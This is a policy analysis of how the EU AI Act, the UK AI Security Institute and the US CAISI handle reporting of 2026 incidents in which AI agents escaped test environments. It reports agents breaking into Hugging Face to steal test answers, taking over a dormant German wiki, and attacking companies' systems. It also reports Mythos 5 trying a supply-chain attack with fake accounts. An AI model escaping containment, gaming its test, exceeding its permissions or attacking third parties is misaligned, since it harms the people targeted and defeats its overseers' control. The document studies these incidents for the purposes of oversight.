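| RubyGems (OpenAI) | May | Unclear | Unclear, but the Office knew by 18 September | No, as of 18 September | 11 September |

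The wiki and RubyGems cases happened in the spring, but the public did not hear of them until weeks after the Hugging Face breach.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two of its models in an environment it had meant to keep closed. The models escaped onto the internet and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The Next Web reported that they did so to steal the hidden answers to the test they were taking. One of the two was Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, but OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it had never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

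OpenAI disclosed the breach itself, calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident" (quoted in Law360, *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*). It did so by 22 July, when the Romanian edition of Forbes covered the announcement (Pană, 2026, *Modele AI de la OpenAI au compromis, în timpul unei evaluări interne*). According to Tech Policy Press, this was the first reported case of an AI agent launching such an operation unexpectedly and on its own.

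It is harder to establish when OpenAI found out. Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, at first assumed from the sophistication of the attack that a leading AI lab was behind it, which suggests that Hugging Face noticed the intruder before it knew whose it was. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) dates the breach to July, so at most three weeks passed between the breach and the announcement. The known dates are not enough to determine whether OpenAI met the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches.

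OpenAI seems to have filed a formal report on the Hugging Face breach. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* states that the company reported this case to the AI Office but not the RubyGems case. Herbosch also writes that OpenAI disclosed the breach to the Office.

### Anthropic's models and three outside companies

Anthropic said on Thursday 30 July that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Foo's Reuters report *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Fortune (2026) dates the statement to the Friday. In September 2026, Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

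By then Anthropic had disclosed a fourth break-in, and UK government testers had reported a separate incident. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned, meaning it conflicted with what their developers wanted. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases it examined.

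The later disclosures matter for the AI Office because the announcement of 30 July did not give the full number of incidents. A company can openly report the incidents it has found while others remain undiscovered.

Meta, which has not accepted the Code's deadlines, had a similar incident. CNN reported it in August 2026 in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*.

### What the Commission knew before the public did

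On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of the incidents "bilaterally before they become public", Foo reported. One official added that the companies were still supplying information and that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally. Around the same time, the MEP Brando Benifei complained that he and others had learned from a corporate blog that the OpenAI agent had escaped.

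Both statements can be true. The officials were speaking for the Commission, while Benifei sits in the Parliament, and Article 55 of the AI Act does not require companies to report to the Parliament or the public. Benifei's complaint is therefore mainly about the law, which lets the company or the Commission decide when anyone else hears of an incident.

The officials' statement is also limited evidence of prompt reporting, because they did not say how long before publication the companies had been in touch. Nor did they say whether either company had filed a serious incident report. A formal report commits signatories of the Code to updates every four weeks and a root cause analysis, while a phone call or a briefing does not. If OpenAI filed its report on Hugging Face on 22 July, the Code called for an update by 19 August unless the company had resolved the incident by then.

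For OpenAI, Euractiv's later reporting largely answers the question of whether there was a formal report. For Anthropic, it remains unclear.

### The dormant German wiki

From late August, another case emerged, in which outside researchers found that OpenAI agents had taken over an abandoned German-language wiki. According to The Next Web, the agents occupied it for two months in the spring, wrote roughly 18,000 posts there (about 300 a day) and communicated with each other through the site.

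On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged what its agents had done and called it a case of misalignment. Its leadership had known for weeks by then, as Reuters had established. If the company had to report the incident, the Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches had already passed, and the 15-day deadline for most other harms probably had too. But nobody had shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm.

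Press accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki to the AI Office. In early September, The Next Web, relaying Reuters, wrote that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed receiving a report about the wiki but would not say when it had arrived. He said incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company intended to take. On 18 September, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki.

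Both accounts seem to go back to the same remarks, because Euractiv links its statement to its earlier article on the "tick-box" warning. Regnier may have confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report, meaning the one on Hugging Face, and reporters who had asked about the wiki may have thought he meant a report on the wiki. It may also be that OpenAI did file a report on the wiki and Euractiv misunderstood him.

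The evidence is not enough to decide between the two accounts. The Next Web attributes the confirmation to a named official, but second-hand. Euractiv's article is later, and its reporter had just asked the Commission about another incident that OpenAI had not reported. But the spokesperson's answer in that article concerns only RubyGems, and the statement about the wiki is Euractiv's own.

Whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident would show how it interprets its duty to report. If it did, it was willing to report an incident with no proven harm. If it did not, it reported only the one of its three cases that had an obvious victim.

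### RubyGems

On Friday 11 September, independent security researchers published an account of another incident. They said that in May, OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry from which programmers download software, and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI disputes part of this account, saying its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit any flaw.

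A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report. This is the clearest official statement about reporting in any of the four cases. The spokesperson did not say that the incident was serious enough to require a report, so the statement is not a finding that OpenAI broke the law. If the agents only retrieved public information, there was probably nothing to report. If they tried to break in and failed, the incident would be at most a near miss.

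Euractiv inferred that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty to report "serious incidents" rather narrowly, because OpenAI had reported only the Hugging Face breach, apparently the most severe of the three incidents. That inference is weaker if The Next Web is right about the wiki.

Outsiders brought both the wiki and the RubyGems incidents to light. OpenAI's agents had been active in public forums and software repositories, the kinds of places the Code suggests signatories monitor. The Next Web points out that neither OpenAI nor the AI Office discovered the activity on the wiki, and that a reporting system is weak if it depends on the provider noticing first. Hugging Face had a security team and a reason to investigate, but a wiki that nobody uses has no such defender, so an AI agent can occupy it for two months without anyone complaining.

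### OpenAI's reporting framework

When OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident on 5 September, it said it was past time for the industry to agree on standards for reporting misalignment and promised a disclosure framework within weeks. Pressure on the company grew over the following days. The RubyGems account appeared on 11 September. That weekend, the heads of several leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to step up their safety work after Anthropic's chief executive called for coordination on better standards. Current and former employees of AI companies had also gone public with their concerns.

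OpenAI published its framework on 16 September and disclosed further cases of misalignment in the same post. Euractiv describes the framework as an internal one meant to speed up incident reporting.

The Code does not say whose awareness of an incident starts its reporting deadlines. If an engineer notices an agent's odd behaviour in May and senior staff learn of it in August, the company can argue that the deadline ran from August. An internal rule requiring employees to report such observations to senior staff within days would weaken that argument and get the information to the AI Office sooner.

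But a company's own framework cannot change what Article 55 requires, and OpenAI can amend its framework whenever it likes. Before the framework appeared, The Next Web wrote that the question was whether it would set a threshold for incidents that do no damage, since the wiki incident was one and the Code has no obvious deadline for them. A threshold for publishing an incident would not necessarily apply to reporting it to the AI Office, so OpenAI could describe a case in a blog post and still conclude that it did not have to file a report.

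A Commission spokesperson said the Commission was in contact with OpenAI and other leading developers about planned changes to how they align and control their models.

### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, 22 days after its enforcement powers began. More than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Code has fewer than 30 signatories, so the Office must also have written to companies that have not signed it.

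The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55, which include reporting incidents.

Borak notes that the requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The incidents probably influenced the questions on security. But the Office questioned more than 30 companies, most with no known incident, and also asked about copyright, so the requests look more like a general compliance check than an inquiry into what happened at Hugging Face.

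The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president responsible for technology, said in an interview that the requests did not go to every provider, because the Commission had been in close dialogue with some developers in recent months. OpenAI and Anthropic may have been among those it left out. Both had been talking to the Commission since July, and later reports describe separate requests to them in October. If so, the companies with the best-known incidents were not among the first to receive formal questions, though the Commission was already questioning them informally.

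### Virkkunen's speeches and the October requests

On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported similar news three days later.

Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, citing Euronews. A poor answer to the formal requests that followed could lead to a fine or a test of the model, which poor voluntary documents could not.

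Also on 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about the incidents. According to the European Commission, the experts discussed models escaping human control, how well people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. In its account, the Commission does not mention a formal alert from the Panel to the Office.

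Opening the meeting, Virkkunen said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered three topics. The first was security, including whether companies ran their models in environments that the models could not break out of. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she listed the topics as security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used, but did not name the companies.

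The question about closed environments addresses the central issue in the Hugging Face case. Asking every leading developer about it was sensible, because models from Anthropic and Meta had also entered other companies' systems during tests. External evaluation also matters because a company that tests its own models may overlook faults in its test environment.

Virkkunen also said on 9 October that the EU's existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). That was a political judgement. Lawyers were already disputing whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt.

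Euronews also wrote that the EU was "investigating" the two companies. That was true in the ordinary sense of the word, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either.

### The November questions and a possible formal investigation

In November, more details emerged about what the Commission wanted to know from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Uuk's summary of a report by the news site Rapporteur, a Commission spokesperson said the main questions were how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also wanted information about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor, a subject the Scientific Panel had discussed in October.

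It is unclear whether the Commission sent new requests in November or the press was describing the October ones in more detail, since the contents overlap. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates the requests about the incidents to October and says they asked for more detail on the breaches and whether any organisations based in the EU had been hit.

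The AI Office's question about the number of incidents shows that, four months after the Hugging Face breach, it could not rely on the reports it had received for a complete count. The question may have been partly routine, but the RubyGems case, which researchers made public, had given the Office good reason to ask.

Whether the incidents affected the EU also matters legally, because the Office can test a model for systemic risk only if the risk exists at EU level. In their November open letter to EU leaders, three policy organisations wrote that AI systems had attacked European IT systems during incidents in which their developers lost control of them. The Commission was still trying to establish how far that was true. A German-language wiki is an obvious candidate for an attacked European system, although its language does not show where its servers or owner are.

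Meanwhile, the Office was briefing the EU's advisory bodies. On 16 November it gave the Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, an overview of technological developments that included incidents. The AI Board met on 18 November, and Uuk's summary of the meeting does not mention the consultation the Office would need before formally testing an OpenAI or Anthropic model. The Scientific Panel held its second regular meeting, and its first in person, on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

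On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc, who relays the report, writes that proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. As of 6 December, neither company was known to be facing a formal case.

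The same people told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Such a case would use the incidents as evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic did beforehand, rather than examine whether either company reported an incident late. Legal experts had already questioned in October whether the Act covers such conduct, because the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's break-ins both happened during testing, and the Act exempts research.

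## Whether the duty covers models still being tested

The Act's research exemption matters because many of the 2026 incidents began in company tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google, following disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible. If the exemption covers such tests, a company whose model breaks into a third party's systems may have no duty to tell the AI Office.

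### What the Act exempts

The Act's current text, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains two research exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts any AI system or model, and its output, that someone has "specifically developed and put into service" with scientific research and development as its "sole purpose". Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. This activity must still comply with other EU law, and the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

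Article 2(6) exempts certain models for as long as they are used only for scientific research. Article 2(8) matters more for the incidents of 2026 because it exempts the research, testing and development that every commercial model goes through before release.

Article 3's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Under the same article, a company becomes the provider of a model only by placing it on the market. Since Article 55 imposes its duties on providers, the Act, read literally, gives a company no duty to report incidents with a model it has not released.

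### The argument that testing is out of reach

Constantin reports that some lawyers think the research exemption puts testing beyond the Act. Küsters, who works on digital policy at the think tank cep, also argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that Article 2(8) exempts OpenAI's evaluation and that the reporting duty applies only to models on the market. He concludes that companies have no clear channel for reporting such a case to the AI Office.

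Küsters calls this gap structural, because companies run their most demanding tests of a model's capabilities before they release it. They may also remove safeguards for those tests. Arnold and Llerena (2026) report in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity. The exemption would therefore apply when a model is least restricted.

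The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover real-world testing, but that limit does not appear to apply here, even though a model that breaks into Hugging Face is acting in the real world. Article 3(57) defines such testing as something a company does deliberately, to gather data on an AI system outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI was trying to keep its models inside a closed environment. Even if the limit applied, it would only remove the exemption, and OpenAI would still have to be the model's provider before Article 55 applied.

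It would also be hard to argue that a model enters the market by escaping. Under the Act, making a model available means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", and a company that loses control of a model has not supplied it to anyone. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around concepts such as placing on the market. He compared it with the EU's liability rules for defective products, which let manufacturers argue that they never meant a product to leave their control. He asked whether it is enough for an AI company to say that it did not want the incident, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one.

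### The argument that the Act reaches into testing

Küsters's argument has a factual weakness because he attributes the Hugging Face breach to an unreleased model. OpenAI was also testing Sol, which was already on the market, and Article 2(8) exempts only activity before a model's release.

The Act's text also gives some support to a wider duty. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use. A company can hardly do that for development if its duties begin only when development is over. Recital 115 likewise extends reporting to incidents that stem from a model's development.

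But these provisions do not show that the duties apply to a model the company never releases. They could also mean only that a company that has released a model must account for how it developed that model. The reporting duty in point (c) of Article 55, which act legal quotes in full, does not mention development, while point (b) does. A court could treat that difference as deliberate.

The third argument comes from the Commission's guidelines, which treat a model's lifecycle as beginning "at the start of the large pre-training run", as PPC Land reports. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. According to Freshfields, the guidelines treat the model as the same one throughout its development, release and use. Signatories of the Code have similarly agreed to assess risks along the whole lifecycle and to continue developing a model only if they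 judge its risks acceptable.

The guidelines are most useful for models already released, because they connect later tests to a model on the market. For unreleased models, they conflict with the definition in Article 3, and guidelines cannot override the Act.

### What the Commission has said

The Commission has given two answers, with different arguments. In early September it told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including testing of the kind OpenAI and Anthropic did, might count as placing it on the market, and that it planned to assess each incident separately. Two weeks later, it told Soares that providers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply from the large pre-training run until the model's "retirement", but it did not mention the duty to report.

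The argument that testing can amount to market placement would extend the duty to unreleased models, but it needs a limit. The Commission already treats internal use as market placement if it is essential to a service the company provides to others or affects people's rights in the EU. A company has to test a model before selling it, so one could call all testing essential. Article 2(8) would then exempt almost nothing, and a court is unlikely to accept that. The Commission would have a better case if a company's staff were already relying on the model for their work when the incident happened.

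Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach was "not enough for legal certainty". Companies have to decide within days whether to report an incident, and a promise to assess each case afterwards does not help them decide.

OpenAI's own filings do not settle whether the duty covers models still being tested either. Some accounts suggest that OpenAI reported the German wiki incident, but Hennis points out that the Commission did not name an article requiring the report. A company can also file a report as a precaution without accepting that it had to.

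### Why the Hugging Face breach was probably reportable

In an October 2026 article in the online publication Lawfare, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

Sol's presence in the test supports that distinction. Suppose OpenAI had tested only the unreleased model, and that model had escaped and broken into Hugging Face in the same way. The damage would have been the same, but OpenAI could have argued that it was not the model's provider and that Article 2(8) exempted the test. The AI Office's right to hear of the breach would then have depended on which models OpenAI was testing.

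The distinction works only if Sol contributed to the breach. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the internal-only model had "the broadest confirmed role in the incident". But a model does not need to have the largest role, because the definition of a serious incident includes indirect causes and the Code refers to a model's "involvement". According to Küsters, copies of the models shared working exploits on an improvised message board, where others could reuse them. If copies of Sol posted or used any of these exploits, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that Sol was not involved.

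Once a released model brings an incident within the duty, the report should also cover what the unreleased model did. The Code asks signatories to describe the chain of events, and OpenAI could not explain this chain without mentioning the unreleased model, which played the largest part.

Even if the Act covers the test, the breach would still have to cause one of the harms in Article 3(49) or count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Commission's wider reading.

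### Three kinds of model

Most future incidents during tests will involve one of three kinds of model.

| Model | Is it on the market? | Duty to report a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| A released model under test | Yes | Almost certainly |
| An unreleased successor of a released model | Arguably, if both come from the same pre-training run | Probably if they do, doubtful if not |
| A model used only inside the company | Only if internal use counts as placement | Doubtful, but more likely if people in the EU use it or a product depends on it |

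A model already on sale is not exempt while it is being tested, because Article 2(8) covers only testing before release and Article 2(6) covers only models that serve science alone. The company could object that customers never had access to the version under test. OpenAI, for example, had removed Sol's usual filters. But those filters are an addition to the model, and the guidelines treat it as the same model throughout. If switching off a filter created a new, unreleased model, a company could avoid the duty by doing so before each dangerous test.

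Under the guidelines, all later development by the original provider counts as work on the same model. If a company trains its released model further to produce a stronger successor, the Commission could say that the company is still developing a model on the market. On that reading, an incident with the successor would be reportable even before its release. If the company instead started again with a new pre-training run, the successor would be a new model with its own lifecycle.

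A product's name or version number does not show which of these is true. The company knows, and the AI Office can probably ask it, since it is the provider of the earlier model. A company could still challenge the Commission's approach if the successor had taken much more compute to train than the original. Under the guidelines' one-third rule, an outside company that heavily fine-tunes a model becomes a provider, so it would seem odd if the original developer could use any amount of compute without creating a new model.

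For a successor from a new pre-training run, the duty might begin on release but also cover earlier incidents. Suppose a model causes a serious incident during a test in May and the company releases it in July. The company would become the model's provider in July and, already knowing about the incident, would have to report it. This reading fits both the Act's definitions and Recital 115, but the Commission has not endorsed it. The AI Office would also receive the report two months after the incident. If the test had gone so badly that the company abandoned the model, the AI Office would have no right to a report.

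Companies may use a model only in-house, to write code or help develop the next one. Andrš warns them against assuming that the Act exempts such models. Before the incidents, Matteo Pistillo of the safety organisation Apollo Research had analysed the question in detail in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025).

His main argument starts from the Act's rules on AI systems, which apply to a company that puts a system into service, including by supplying it "for own use in the Union". A model that does useful work in a company is normally part of a system, with access to tools and data. Under Recital 97, a company's own model should count as placed on the market when the company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The exemption in Article 2(8) would end at that point.

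Pistillo also points out that without this reading, the Act could apply to a company's simpler in-house tools but not to its most capable models, which are often unreleased.

The argument has gaps, and Pistillo calls the question open. The argument depends on a recital, while for models Article 2(1) mentions only placement on the market. The same recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Own use must also be "in the Union", so an American company whose staff use a model only in California could argue that it falls outside the Act, though that defence would be much weaker if its engineers in Dublin used the model too.

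Pistillo's argument does not cover a model that the company has only tested, because nobody has put it into service. Whether it covers the internal model in the Hugging Face case therefore depends largely on whether OpenAI's staff were already using the model for other work, which the label "internal-only" does not establish.

OpenAI also called it a "research model", which raises the question of whether Article 2(6) exempts it as a model whose "sole" purpose is science. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, so a model with several purposes does not qualify. He compares the Act with the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes scientific research done "under controlled conditions" from research aimed at developing products. On this view, Article 2(6) would exempt a model trained only to study how deception arises in AI, but not one that helps a company train its next commercial model. A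 model that escapes onto the internet is also hard to describe as under controlled conditions.

The comparison is useful but not conclusive, because the chemicals law limits scientific research to less than one tonne of a substance a year and AI has no obvious equivalent. As Pistillo notes, some pure science is enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and the EU's data protection rules define scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded work.

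### What would settle the question

The Commission could answer this most quickly by stating in its guidelines when a model being tested counts as on the market and whether the duty to report begins before release. Küsters also suggests changing the Code or creating a separate mechanism for incidents during pre-release testing. Guidance would work well for signatories of the Code, but a company that has not signed, such as Meta, could ignore it and argue its case in court.

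The AI Office can do some of this work without resolving the dispute. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators could check whether companies keep their commitments under the Code, which include reassessing risks after serious incidents. He also wants regulators to specify what they might require of companies, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed a safety problem.

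Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the existing text. It could do so if, for example, the Commission fined a company over an incident during testing and the company appealed. That could take years, and the case might not settle the hardest question, which is whether the duty covers models that a company never releases. The Commission would have good reason to choose a case involving a released model, or to rely on the duty to assess risks, as Bloomberg's sources suggest it may do with OpenAI and Anthropic. The court could then decide the case without answering that question.

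An amendment could settle all three cases. The 2026 simplification law left both research exemptions unchanged, but lawmakers adopted it on 8 July, eight days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Lagodinsky told MLex that the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to cover models that escape their tests. The Commission has shown less interest in changing the Act. In September, a spokesperson said that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, according to Soares.

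Lawmakers could follow California's SB 53, a 2025 law that expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. But covering internal use is not enough. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the Hugging Face breach was arguably not reportable even under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, mainly because those laws define an incident narrowly.

The wording would also have to avoid discouraging tests. A company that must report what goes wrong in an evaluation has a reason to run fewer evaluations, or easier ones. Arnold and Llerena recommend minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that companies cannot avoid reporting by not looking for problems. They also recommend giving companies more time to report less urgent incidents. Article 55 already requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk, but whether that requirement covers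 a model that has never left the company is open to the same dispute as the duty to report.

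## The UK and US institutes, which evaluate without legal powers

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test many of the models that the AI Office supervises. Neither can make a company hand over a model, answer a question or report an incident. They depend on agreements with developers, their own tests and what companies choose to tell them.

### The UK institute

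The UK government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it is now a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its founding document is a policy paper, not a statute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute "is not a regulator", that it will not be responsible for release decisions, and that it does not aim to certify any system as safe. If a test shows that a model helps people plan cyberattacks, the institute can warn the company and ministers, but the company still decides whether to release the model.

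The UK AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year. It has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Its chief technology officer used to lead the governance team at OpenAI.

Companies voluntarily let the institute test models before release. The institute says it also has "privileged access to their development approaches", which probably matters as much as access to the models. Testers who know how a company built its safeguards can look for weaknesses more efficiently, and the company can still fix them before release.

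This arrangement came under strain in September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life sciences, to a group of US organisations without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The institute tested OpenAI's Astra model around the same time.

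Later that month, the White House asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. The companies had just launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The stated reason was to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models (Reuters, 2026, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*).

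The administration then changed its mind. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that US developers could again give the institute early access. The episode lasted only a few weeks, but the institute had no legal means of ending it.

No law requires companies to tell the institute about incidents either. The 2023 paper raised the possibility of supporting a process for AI companies to disclose information to the bodies responsible for public safety, and another for academics and the public to report harms. It described all the institute's information sharing as voluntary.

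The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which is before Parliament, would go much further than reporting. Nobody in Britain would be allowed to develop superintelligent AI, and the government would have to keep watch on systems that might lead to it and limit them. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill and the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed it, but it is unlikely to pass without government support. In describing the bill, Jones does not mention a duty to report incidents to the institute or any new powers for it.

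### The incident in the institute's own tests

The AI Security Institute's best-documented incident of 2026 happened in its own laboratory. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a cybersecurity test. According to its *Incident Report*, the testers had given AI agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to see what an attacker could do with them. They had run the same challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

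AI agents took 19 unauthorized actions during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (Abdullahi, 2026, *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*). The agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK AI Security Institute catches OpenAI, Anthropic breaches in model tests*. In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will later install. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted, but still calls the incident serious.

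The institute published its report, with a full technical account, on 4 August, a week after the discovery. OpenAI's leadership knew about the German wiki for weeks before the company confirmed it. The institute's task was easier because it ran the test and held the logs. It also had less to lose commercially, although admitting that its own agents had attacked strangers was embarrassing for a body that studies such risks.

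The AI Security Institute then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, describes tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of tests and a review of how staff design them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work. Most evaluations could resume that week, about two months after the incident.

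The institute also wanted to know why the model had behaved this way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and analysed the model's actions and reasoning. They found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, although less prominently.

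A company's own incident report could not easily provide that last finding. Anthropic did its own analysis of the same events, but a government tester with access to several companies' models can check whether a fault belongs to one product or to the whole industry. The AI Office will need the same ability to judge whether an incident points to a systemic risk.

It is unclear whether Anthropic or OpenAI would have had to report this incident to the AI Office. Sol was already on the market, so its provider could not rely on the research exemption alone. But the attempted attack apparently caused none of the harms in Article 3(49), which makes it closer to a near miss than to a serious incident. Some of the other unsanctioned actions might have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Commission's wider reading. Even without a report, the AI Office could read about the incident on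 the institute's website.

### CAISI

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department, was called the AI Safety Institute under the Biden administration. Its access to models depends on agreements, the first of which it signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes those two as the first of their kind between the US government and industry.

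In May 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, under which it evaluates their models before release. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Those two are memorandums of understanding, which normally record the parties' intentions without creating legally enforceable duties.

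CAISI has far less money than its British counterpart. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, who also runs NIST, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The Hugging Face breach happened in the same month.

Some members of Congress want to strengthen the US centre. In June, a committee of the House of Representatives unanimously advanced a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee also advanced a bill requiring NIST to set up a voluntary programme for tracking flaws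 in AI.

Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have a broader draft that would establish CAISI in law, add safety provisions for the most advanced models and override many state AI laws. Depending on the final wording, it could give the US a federal reporting duty or remove some existing state duties. It was still a draft as of late June.

A statute would protect CAISI from being closed or renamed by the next administration, but would not in itself let it demand anything from a company. The think tank CNAS (2025) said technical expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies, with the government "playing catch-up". Extra money would help the government catch up, but would not make a developer disclose an incident.

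### Washington's new reporting demand

Most of the US government's response to the incidents came from the White House. In June, before the summer's incidents, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release. Earlier drafts proposed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the scheme is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

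The order also provides for a clearinghouse on AI cybersecurity and classified tests of models, according to the entry *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Officials finished the framework for the voluntary reviews by the 1 August deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House would not say whether it planned to publish the framework. A company that had not attended the briefing might therefore not know what the reviews involved.

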